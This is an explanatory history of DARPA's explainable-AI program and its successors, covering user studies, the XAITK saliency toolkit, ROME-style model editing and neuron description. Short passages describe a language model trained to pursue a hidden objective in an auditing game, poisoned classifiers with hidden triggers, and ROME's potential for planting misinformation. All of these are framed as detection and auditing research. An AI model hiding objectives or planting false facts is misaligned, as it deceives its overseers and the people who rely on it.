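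Mismatched explanations were worse than none. People who saw them worked quickly and rejected many of the system's correct answers, so they trusted it less than it deserved. This distrust is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. Nourani and colleagues concluded that designers should test explanations on people before adding them to a system.

The experiment tested only false explanations that users had a good chance of noticing, because the researchers had checked that the mismatched explanations did not happen to highlight anything useful. A post hoc method may instead give a sensible reason that the model did not use, and people might believe it and trust the system too much.

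After the 20 questions, the three groups that had seen the system's answers predicted how it would answer questions about new videos. They did about equally well, although real explanations had improved performance on the main task. This is hard to reconcile with IHMC's chain, in which explanations improve performance by improving people's mental model of the system. A marked stretch of video can help someone check one answer without teaching them when the system tends to fail. The prediction test may also have missed something people had learned.

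### First impressions of a kitchen inspector's tool

The researchers next studied whether explanations could correct a misleading first impression. Anchoring bias is the tendency to give early information too much weight in later judgments. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on this bias. The XAI program and the National Science Foundation funded the work, and the analysis covered 110 students.

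The students used a version of the cooking system to check whether a restaurant's staff were following rules such as "Employees must not use pineapples more than 3 days a week". They had 30 kitchen videos, six for each weekday. A student could search for an action, object and place, and the system sorted the videos into those that matched and those that did not.

Four rules involved things the system recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half the students checked the reliable rules first, and the others began with the unreliable ones. About half of each group saw explanations.

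Students who began with the system's weaknesses made significantly fewer errors when checking the rules. The effect was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors. These students also underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Explanations had no significant effect on either the errors or the underestimation.

The students then looked at 12 pairs, each a search and a video frame, and predicted whether the system would call each pair a match. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who had not and 50% expected from guessing. But the students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. This was clearest among those who had started with the system's weaknesses.

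Explanations reduced the number of searches students ran for each rule but did not save a significant amount of time, so the practical benefit was small.

Nourani and colleagues think that students who first saw the system do well came to rely on it too much. In support, they note that among the students with explanations, those who saw the system's strengths first reported using the explanations more. But students who saw the strengths first also reached the difficult rules last, so tiredness may have caused some of their errors. Tiredness is a less convincing reason why students who saw the weaknesses first had a low opinion of the system's strengths.

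The study was also a poor test of whether people could learn the system's weaknesses. If the system missed a pineapple, the student had to notice it among the many videos listed as non-matches. This may be why the groups did not differ significantly in how they judged the things the system recognised badly.

The researchers suggest that designers give new users a guided introduction that shows mostly the system's strengths, includes occasional errors and explains why they happen. People who explore a system freely may see its best or worst results first by chance, so a guided introduction would give designers some control over first impressions.

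### The scales after the program

Researchers outside the program adopted IHMC's measures. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) includes the satisfaction and trust scales and the curiosity checklist in its catalogue of measurements. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes IHMC's scales as a comprehensive method before proposing a new one. It also reviews the System Causability Scale, which was validated only in one small medical pilot, so IHMC's scale was not the only one with little evidence behind it.

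A Georgia Tech study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyzed people's answers to a combined survey and found three groups of items that varied together. The researchers interpreted these groups as transparency, usability and simulatability (how well a person can work out what the system would do). Scores on the resulting survey correlated with trust and with performance. The correlation with performance is useful because IHMC's small validation of its satisfaction scale had not tested whether satisfied users did better at a task.

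Researchers also changed how they scored people's predictions of an AI's behaviour. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, most of them at Oregon State, warn that the usual scores can mislead. In a study with 69 participants, they tried a measure called "Loss in Value" to find out which people an explanation helped and when. The measure came from the earlier work on scoring predictions, which reused data from Oregon State's reward-bar study.

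The IHMC group kept working on methods after the program ended. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the group's publications up to 2023, including one on the "minimum necessary rigor" for testing people and AI together.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of evaluation: satisfaction, comprehension and team performance. They cite earlier researchers who recommend measuring team performance when people and AI work together, because neither users' opinions nor their mental models reliably predict how much an explanation helps the team. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction and comprehension in their own study because its explanations were not meant to improve team performance.

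### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people performed better with explainable AI than without AI, but found no effect when they compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's predictions. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the predictions. Experiments that compare an explaining system only with unaided people cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

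Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. A person can lower the joint result by overruling the AI when it is right or accepting its answer when it is wrong, and an explanation helps only if it lets the person tell whether the AI is right.

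Some explanations can work even when the average effect is close to zero. In the first cooking study, people could watch the marked stretch of video and see whether someone had cut the orange. Users can rarely check an answer so directly with a heat map or a list of scores.

Researchers who interpret language models seldom test their explanations on people. They usually test an explanation on the model itself, for example by altering its internal activations or by having a second language model predict those activations from a written description. The second method resembles IHMC's prediction task, with a model in place of the user, but the resemblance doesn't show that IHMC's work influenced it.

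*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which four teams of researchers investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The game measured performance on a realistic task, but its participants were experts. The successful teams could also study the training data and the model's behaviour, so the game could not show how much the interpretability tools had contributed.

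## The toolkit and what the US government did next, 2021–2026

When the XAI program ended in 2021, its managers judged that it had laid a foundation for explainable AI and stimulated research inside and outside its teams, but they also listed many problems that remained unsolved. DARPA had expected the teams to contribute prototype software to a shared toolkit. Kitware, a New York company that had been a partner on the Berkeley team, led the effort to assemble it as the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). The Pentagon later brought one part of the toolkit into its own AI testing.

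### The managers' verdict

The managers found no universal method of explanation, because different users need different explanations. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. The managers thought systems that could recognise the kind of user and adjust their explanations to suit were still far beyond the state of the art. UCLA's X-ToM had adapted its hints to what each user knew, but only in one narrow game.

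The managers were also dissatisfied with how researchers measured explanations. User studies remained the best test, but developers needed measures that were well understood and easy to apply, and the managers expected these to require more help from psychology. In their experience, the most effective teams had combined computer scientists with experimental psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, though researchers often had to be pushed into such collaborations.

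The managers also suggested that training a network to explain its outputs might improve its accuracy, because the training gives it extra information to learn from, which can improve its internal representations. They added that this may not always happen, and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

The program left datasets, metrics and questionnaires that other researchers used, but no agreed account of what makes an explanation correct. Five years later, at least some researchers thought the foundations still needed work. Srinivas (2026) introduces a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, titled *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. Some later writers credit the program with funding LIME and Grad-CAM, but both predate it.

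### A catalogue and a package

XAITK combines a common software framework with a searchable repository of independent contributions. The repository has more than 30 entries, including code, datasets, demonstrations, questionnaires and technical reports. Many come from projects described in earlier sections, such as the after-action review and the cutset networks. Others include an SRI tool that outlines brain tumours in scans and predicts life expectancy, and a "Stakeholder Playbook" on the explanations that lawyers, procurement officers and policymakers need.

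One entry in the toolkit is a system for detecting poisoned classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger. The program's researchers also built a tool for inspecting poisoned training data and applied it to a dataset from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. This is a small but direct example of XAI work serving another government program.

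The catalogue does not show when entries were last changed, so its length is a poor guide to how much of the software still works. It also has no separate entries under computer vision for RISE and network dissection, two of the program's best-known methods.

However, RISE is part of xaitk-saliency, the framework that Kitware has maintained. Kitware's *Release Notes* list 21 versions, from 0.2.0 to 0.14.1. DepScope's *xaitk-saliency*, an automated index entry last updated on 10 February 2026, lists the next version, 0.14.2.

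### Separating the masks from the scores

The package makes saliency maps for models whose internals the user cannot access. According to *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023), one part of the package perturbs the image, the user's model runs, and a second part generates the map.

1. A perturber takes an image and returns altered copies, each paired with a mask that records where the image changed and by how much.
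2. The model processes every copy.
3. A scorer combines the model's outputs with the masks to produce a heat map.

The simplest scorer takes the classifier's probability for the whole picture and subtracts its probability when part of the picture is hidden. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.2 when the ears are hidden and 0.8 when the tail is hidden, the ears score 0.7 and the tail scores 0.1. RISE's scorer instead averages the results of many random masks.

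Object detectors need a different scorer because they return a list of boxes rather than one probability, and the list changes when part of the image is hidden. For each altered copy of the image, the D-RISE scorer finds the box that best matches the original one in position and class, and uses the closeness of that match as the score. If the detector still finds the same pedestrian when her bag is hidden, the bag did not matter much to the detection.

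A perturber does not depend on the model's task, so users can combine it with different scorers. The package's two methods for detectors use the same scorer but different perturbers. One covers the image with RISE's stretched grid, and the other uses random rectangles whose height and width the user sets in pixels.

| Task | Method | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Covering one patch at a time | Zeiler and Fergus, before the program |
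| Image classification | RISE | Boston University, on the Berkeley team |
| Object detection | D-RISE | Two of RISE's three authors, with others |
| Finding similar images | Similarity-based saliency maps | Anthony Hoogs of Kitware and two co-authors |
| Reinforcement learning | Blur maps for Atari agents | Oregon State |

The table shows the package as Hu and colleagues described it in 2023. XAITK's *Implementations* adds a variant, MC-RISE. All these methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the package works with any machine-learning software. It therefore leaves out Grad-CAM and I-GOS, which need gradients. It also leaves out everything that is not a saliency map, such as Berkeley's written reasons and Oregon State's reward bars. Kitware seems to have chosen the methods for engineering reasons, since heat maps had done no better than the alternatives in the program's user studies.

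### Comparing two detectors

Hu and colleagues begin their main example by imagining two models that detect aircraft in overhead images equally well. One has learned to recognise wings and engines, while the other relies on the aircraft's shadow and would fail wherever there was no shadow. Testing both models on similar images would not reveal this difference, but a saliency map might.

They then compared two real detectors, TPH-YOLOv5 and CenterNet, on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 aerial images with more than 540,000 marked objects. TPH-YOLOv5 scored 30.8 and CenterNet 25.9 for mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The researchers picked sample images in which both detectors were confident, altered them with random rectangles and drew a map for each detection. For pedestrians, TPH-YOLOv5 depended mostly on the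 head and feet, and CenterNet on the torso. For cars, TPH-YOLOv5 seemed to depend more on the side mirrors.

Hu and colleagues call the two detectors' performance similar, but the better score is almost a fifth higher. The maps suggest that the detectors use different features, but they don't show which detector is safer to use, since heads, feet and torsos are all reasonable evidence of a pedestrian. The comparison found nothing like the aircraft's shadow. A tester who worried about TPH-YOLOv5's reliance on feet would still have to try it on people whose feet are hidden behind walls.

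The researchers left open whether any measurable property of a map predicts how well a model performs on new data. They mention entropy, which is low when a map concentrates on a few pixels, and the package now calculates it. For a map of four pixels, the entropy is 1.39 if all have equal weight and 0.17 if one has 97% of the weight and the others 1% each. But a map can concentrate on the wrong place, so low entropy does not show that the map is faithful or that the model is sound.

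In a second example, Kitware researchers studied people whom a surveillance system might confuse, using MARS, a dataset of 1,261 pedestrians filmed by six cameras. For each pair of similar people, they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, using features from an existing recognition network. They then covered parts of the pictures to map what the classifier relied on, such as a shirt logo or a pair of shoes. They evaluated the maps with RISE's insertion and deletion metrics and compared them with random maps, so the DARPA program's metrics were still in use after it ended.

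These maps explain the new classifier, but not why the recognition network confuses the two people. That may be enough for a guard who wants to know where to look. Hu and colleagues suggest that the maps could reduce false matches, but they do not describe measuring how often people make false matches.

### Into the Pentagon's testing program

After xaitk-saliency received an honourable mention in a 2021 hackathon, Kitware reported early talks with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center about using the package for testing. The Pentagon then merged that centre into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. The package moved to CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC).

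JATIC develops software for testing AI models across the department. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the problem as fragmentation, in which different programs build their own test tools with little guarantee that the tools will work together. Kitware supplies JATIC with XAITK and with the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which alters images as particular sensors or conditions would. The company is exploring how to use the two together, so that a saliency map helps explain why a model fails on an altered image.

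The documentation for XAITK acknowledges CDAO support under contract 519TC-23-9-2032. After the first phase, Kitware received $2.2 million for one more year of work on both toolkits. That is slightly above $2 million a year, the most DARPA had expected to give a single XAI team.

A separate package, xaitk-jatic, connects the saliency software to the rest of JATIC. It was last updated on 28 January 2026, according to Anaconda's *xaitk-jatic*. The only change in the notes for the latest version listed there, XAITK's *0.8.1*, is an update to work with a new version of MAITE, the common format in which JATIC's tools receive models and datasets. Kitware was therefore still maintaining the package in early 2026, though this release added no new kind of explanation.

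On 13 November 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programs would continue. The announcement mentions two of the office's larger systems but not JATIC. The office also replaced its website. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that experts urged the office to share more information with the public, as CDAO had done.

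### Who uses it now

The availability of a maintained package does not show that anyone relies on it. DepScope counts 377 downloads of xaitk-saliency a week, but automated systems that reinstall software for every test can produce many of these downloads. Anaconda's figures for xaitk-jatic are even harder to interpret, because they show 67,300 downloads in total but none in the latest six months. Kitware describes wider adoption across the department as a goal of its continuing work. It names no military system that testers accepted, rejected or repaired because of a saliency map.

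OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* is the best public evidence of how people are meant to use the package inside JATIC. It explains how to run the package through checkmaite, a framework that brings many of the JATIC tools together. The user writes Python code, loads a detector and a dataset, and chooses settings such as the number and size of the masks. A reasonable map may take 1,000 masks or more per image. At that rate, a collection the size of VisDrone would need about ten million runs of the detector.

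OpenTeams therefore advises users to apply the package only to a few interesting images, such as those where two models disagree or an attack has succeeded. People have to interpret the maps, so producing thousands would not help much. The tutorial's map of a detected person is noisy with 200 masks, but with 1,000 it shows more clearly that the face, arms and a foot mattered.

The tutorial also addresses the old objection that a mask's colour can affect the result. Black patches may have little effect if a detector looks for white objects against a dark background, while white patches could look like the objects themselves. OpenTeams recommends filling the masks with the dataset's average grey, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

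DARPA designed the program for analysts and operators who knew their own field but not AI. PyPI's *xaitk-saliency* page, however, lists data scientists and developers as the package's audience. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) comes closer to DARPA's original audience because its guidance is for working testers, including those without AI expertise. Kitware has built a web page where users can upload an image, pick a model and see the model's saliency maps without programming, though they must still choose a saliency method and judge the result.

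The change of audience also changes the purpose of an explanation. An operator needs to know whether to trust a system on the next mission, whereas a tester looks for faults before the operator receives it. Saliency maps may suit testers better, because a tester can follow up a suspicious map with another experiment, which an operator seldom has time to do. Kitware acknowledged in *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022) that the maps do not fully explain a model, but said they can show signs of poor training, poisoned data or reliance on an irrelevant feature. Hu and colleagues report no user study with testers.

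### The 2025 call for interpretability research

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attacks, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The stated reason was that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

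The Action Plan recommended pursuing breakthroughs in understanding and controlling the models themselves, which is closer to mechanistic interpretability than the XAI program's goal of helping people use a system. The plan provided no budget for this work, and it does not by itself show that DARPA went on to fund it or that anyone from the XAI teams took part.

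## From editing image generators to editing and labelling language models, 2020–2026

The MIT researchers on the Raytheon BBN team had removed trees and added doors by switching units on or off in an image generator. In 2020 they began to edit the generator's weights instead. Two years later David Bau, a member of the group, helped apply nearly the same formula to facts in a language model. The group also kept working on naming neurons, where its work overlapped with a separate line of research from Google and OpenAI.

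### A layer as a memory

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues wanted to change a rule in an image generator, such as what it draws on top of a tower, so that every later image would follow the new rule. Retraining all the weights on a few edited pictures works badly, because a large network can reproduce those pictures without learning anything general. The researchers therefore changed only one layer, which they treated as a memory.

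Any matrix *W* can store pairs of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*, so that multiplying the matrix by the key roughly returns the value (*v* ≈ *Wk*), an idea that dates from 1972. In a layer of an image generator, the key is the list of features at one position in the image, and the value is the pattern of features that the layer produces there. Keys tend to be similar wherever the same kind of thing appears.

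Let the columns of *K* be the stored keys and the columns of *V* their values. If the trained weights *W*₀ minimise the total squared error ‖*V* − *WK*‖², then *W*₀*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ. Suppose a user wants one key, *q*, to return a new value, *u*. The new weights *W*₁ should still fit the old pairs as closely as possible, but must satisfy *W*₁*q* = *u*. The standard method for minimising under a constraint gives

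*W*₁*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*q*ᵀ

where Λ is a column of unknown numbers. Replacing *VK*ᵀ with *W*₀*KK*ᵀ and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ gives

*W*₁ = *W*₀ + Λ(*C*⁻¹*q*)ᵀ

The constraint then determines Λ:

Λ = (*u* − *W*₀*q*) / (*q*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*)

The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector, *C*⁻¹*q*. That vector depends only on the chosen key and the keys the layer usually receives. The new value affects only the multiple used in each row.

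One of the group's edits put hats on horses. In a two-dimensional version of this edit, each key has the features "horse" and "head", and each value has the features "horsehair" and "hat". The layer has stored the key for a horse's body, (1, 0), four times with the value (1, 0), and the key for a rider's bare head, (0, 1), once with the value (0, 0). The rows of *W*₀ are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 0), and *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1.

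The user wants a horse's head, *q* = (1, 1), to return horsehair and a hat, *u* = (1, 1). It currently returns (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1). Since *C*⁻¹*q* = (0.25, 1) and *q*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q* = 1.25, Λ is (0, 0.8). The update adds 0.8 × (0.25, 1) = (0.2, 0.8) to the second row, and the horse's head then returns (1, 1).

As a side effect, the edit also gives the horse's body 0.2 of a hat and the rider's head 0.8. *C* puts most of the change on the rarer key, which keeps the squared error over the five stored pairs to 0.8. An even split of 0.5 and 0.5 would also give the horse its hat, but the error would be 1.25. A real key in this kind of generator can have 512 features, which leaves more room for a direction that other keys hardly use.

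Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the formula for Λ does not apply exactly. Bau and colleagues kept the direction *C*⁻¹*q* and found Λ by gradient descent.

### Spires, watermarks and reflections

To make an edit, a user copies an object from one generated image and pastes it into another, for example putting a rider's helmet on a horse's head. The user then marks a few similar places to show where the rule should apply. Each edit took about eight seconds on one graphics card.

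The researchers replaced domes with spires in a generator of churches and checked 10,000 images. Their method changed 92.0% of the dome pixels, compared with 41.2% for retraining all the weights, and changed the rest of the picture far less (0.02 against 0.36 on a measure of visible difference). Replacing domes with trees, which never appeared on towers in the generator's training images, worked for 48.7% of the pixels, compared with 10.2% for retraining. Judges who compared the edited spires with images from the original generator found the original images more realistic 63.8% of the time.

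The church generator also produced watermarks, presumably because its training photographs contained them. The researchers used these to compare the new method with their earlier one of switching off units. In 1,000 images, the original generator produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 units removed all the watermarks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 units still left 4 and began to distort the buildings. The rank-one update removed every watermark with little other change, so for this task, editing a direction that combined many units worked better than editing a list of single units.

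Another edit reversed a learned relationship between distant objects. A generator of kitchen images brightened the reflections on a table when windows appeared on the wall. After an update based on 15 pairs of scenes, adding windows dimmed the reflections. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (2022) extended the approach to shape changes and also found that updates to a single layer had a low-rank structure.

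### Finding and changing a fact in GPT

Bau and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that people would want to rewrite rules in other kinds of models, including the language model GPT-3. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this for language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, working mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

A language model of this type splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each token. Every layer adds to that vector. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, and feedforward layers transform each token's vector separately. The researchers used causal tracing to find which of these steps retrieve a fact.

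1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the correct next word is "Seattle", and record all the internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that vector.

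Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the contributions of feedforward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that feedforward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

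They tested this by changing a fact in one such layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME edits the second of the feedforward layer's two matrices. The key is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. To find the new value, the program searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", while penalising changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". It then inserts the key and value with the formula from the 2020 paper, which Meng and colleagues credit. No nonlinear step follows the matrix inside the layer, so the formula gives Λ directly.

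An older test set was too easy, since ordinary retraining of one layer inserted 99.6% of the new facts. The researchers therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The table shows results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same, with the question rephrased | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
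|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Retraining one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Retraining with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model called him the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers found the text slightly less fluent after editing. ROME edits facts in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The researchers presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge rather than a practical way to update them. They developed a related method, MEMIT, for inserting many facts at once.

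### Who paid for the step to language

Both papers acknowledge the XAI program by name and give the same contract number, FA8750-18-C-0004.

| Source of support | Generator rewriting, 2020 | ROME, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, XAI program | Yes | Yes, for Meng and Bau |
| DARPA, SAIL-ON program | Yes | Yes, for Meng and Bau |
| National Science Foundation | Two grants | No |
| Nvidia | Hardware | No |
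| Open Philanthropy | No | AI alignment grant for Meng, Bau and Belinkov |
| Israeli foundations | No | Two awards to Belinkov |

Meng and colleagues also thank three people, including Bill Ferguson, for discussions, encouragement and financial support. The first author of the BBN team's retrospective has the same name as Ferguson.

ROME therefore meets the strictest conditions for direct descent: a shared author, an explicitly borrowed formula and a shared contract. It appeared in February 2022, after the program's research had ended. But the program was not its only source. The view of feedforward layers as key-value memories came from Geva and colleagues in 2021, and causal tracing adapted earlier work on causal mediation in language models. The acknowledgement also does not show what share of the cost each sponsor paid.

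Bau had moved to Northeastern University by the time of the ROME paper. His laboratory studies the internal computations of language models. He also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service that lets outside researchers inspect and alter the activations of large open models. The National Science Foundation announced $9 million for the service in 2024. The service supports the kind of experiment that the XAI program helped pay for.

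### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts were stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already produced correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers, and compared the size of the tracing effect at each layer with the success of the edit there.

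The tracing results and the success of the edits were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

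Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts and found that both tracing effects and edit success peaked in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues' result is compatible with that, but it means that tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override a fact retrieved in another. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact.

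Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task. In the one closest to causal tracing, the program edits the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing effects were related to editing success in that variant, but an early or middle layer was still a better choice than the layer that tracing suggested. The finding undermines the use of tracing to decide where to edit a model, but not the tracing measurements themselves, which record what happens when a vector is restored.

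### Model editing in 2025 and 2026

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, at a layer preset by a software library, without causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had warned that people could use such edits to plant misinformation. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) addressed this risk by using the pattern that ROME's rank-one change leaves in the weights, which can reveal the edited layer.

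The results on newer models are poor. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits about events on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. ROME raised the score from 7.1 to 17.4 on questions that depend on the new information, but the score for leaving other knowledge intact fell from 56.7 to 23.4. The average of the two was therefore worse than with no edit.

Long series of edits do more damage. *ALOE* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their success on CounterFact in two Llama models after streams of up to 1,301 edits. One possible reason is that the matrix *C* in the ROME formula comes from ordinary Wikipedia text, so it protects what the model usually processes but not the facts that earlier edits inserted.

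*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) supports the view that the order of work matters. With 10,000 edits, methods that insert facts one after another fail, while inserting them all in one calculation still works. The paper proposes a step-by-step algorithm that produces exactly the same weights as the single calculation. If the algorithm works in practice, the failure would come from how researchers repeated the edits rather than from the memory model itself.

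Standard tests can also miss harm from editing. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits with the published settings, three of the five scored no better than chance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, even though every edit had succeeded and unrelated answers seemed stable. A carefully tuned method left the MMLU score unchanged, but the edited model distinguished less sharply between cases where it should keep its own answer and cases where it should accept a retrieved document.

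Model editing is still an active research topic that clearly developed from the XAI program, but the original ROME is now used mainly as a baseline and a teaching example. Its update method has held up better than the claim that engineers can use tracing to decide where to apply it.

### From fixed labels to written descriptions

Network dissection could label a neuron only with a concept from its list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), whose authors include Bau and Antonio Torralba, removed this limit with MILAN, a system that writes a phrase to describe each neuron. For example, it might write "patches of grass near animals" for a neuron that responds to grass only when animals are nearby.

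MILAN starts, much as network dissection does, from the image regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 1%, but uses only the 15 strongest images. To learn how people describe such regions, the researchers collected about 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. MILAN then looks for the description *d* of the regions *E* with the highest value of

log p(*d* | *E*) − λ log p(*d*)

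The first term is high if people would use the phrase for these regions. The second favours phrases that people rarely use for other neurons. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.1 for these regions and 0.05 for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001. The vague phrase is then twice as likely as usual, and the specific phrase is 500 times as likely. But with λ = 1, the formula also penalises common words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases, so the researchers set λ to 0.2. The specific phrase still scores higher in this example with that setting.

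On networks it was not trained on, MILAN's descriptions matched human ones better than network dissection's did. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and network dissection 0.24 on a measure of similarity in meaning. MILAN also made odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. The researchers used its descriptions to find neurons that responded to written text in a classifier that had learned to rely on captions, and deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust. The evidence that MILAN descends from network dissection is that the two share authors and that MILAN reuses the earlier procedure for finding active regions.

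In 2023, OpenAI applied automatic description to language models. Researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and had it write an explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by the accuracy of the prediction. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, wrote in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure. He had no part in MILAN, so MILAN's earlier date does not make the OpenAI project its descendant.

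Several of MILAN's researchers, including Torralba, built MAIA at MIT in 2024. It gives a vision-language model tools to generate and edit test images, so the model can run experiments on a neuron before describing it. As neuron descriptions multiplied, *CoSy* (2024) proposed a way to evaluate them, and MILAN is among the methods it covers.

### The rival origin at Google and OpenAI

Mechanistic interpretability also grew out of research that DARPA did not fund. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues at Google published work on feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of a random-noise image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Dissection, by contrast, finds existing pictures that a neuron responds to. Olah later moved to OpenAI, where he, Cammarata and others traced circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that compute something together, such as a curve from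 several edges. Their 2020 paper *Zoom In* set out the programme for this research. Olah then helped to found Anthropic, whose interpretability team extended circuit research to language models.

These researchers knew of network dissection. The 2017 article on feature visualisation cites the dissection finding that single units match concepts more often than random mixtures of units do, and reports a similar impression from its own pictures. The article took this finding as evidence about where to look, but did not adopt the dissection method. The finding came from the original dissection paper, which the XAI program did not fund.

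The DARPA program contributed to a line of research in which researchers name a part of a model, alter it and measure the result. Mechanistic interpretability was a separate line that did not originate in the program. The two have since mixed, and a researcher who edits activations in a language model today may have learned from both.

### Superposition and the move away from neurons

Researchers in both traditions found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's group explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction in the combined activations of several neurons.

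Three concepts can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, a later layer measures how far the activations point in that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the network can set to zero. If the first two are present together, each of their readings is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together, but each neuron takes part in several concepts, so its activations look jumbled. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

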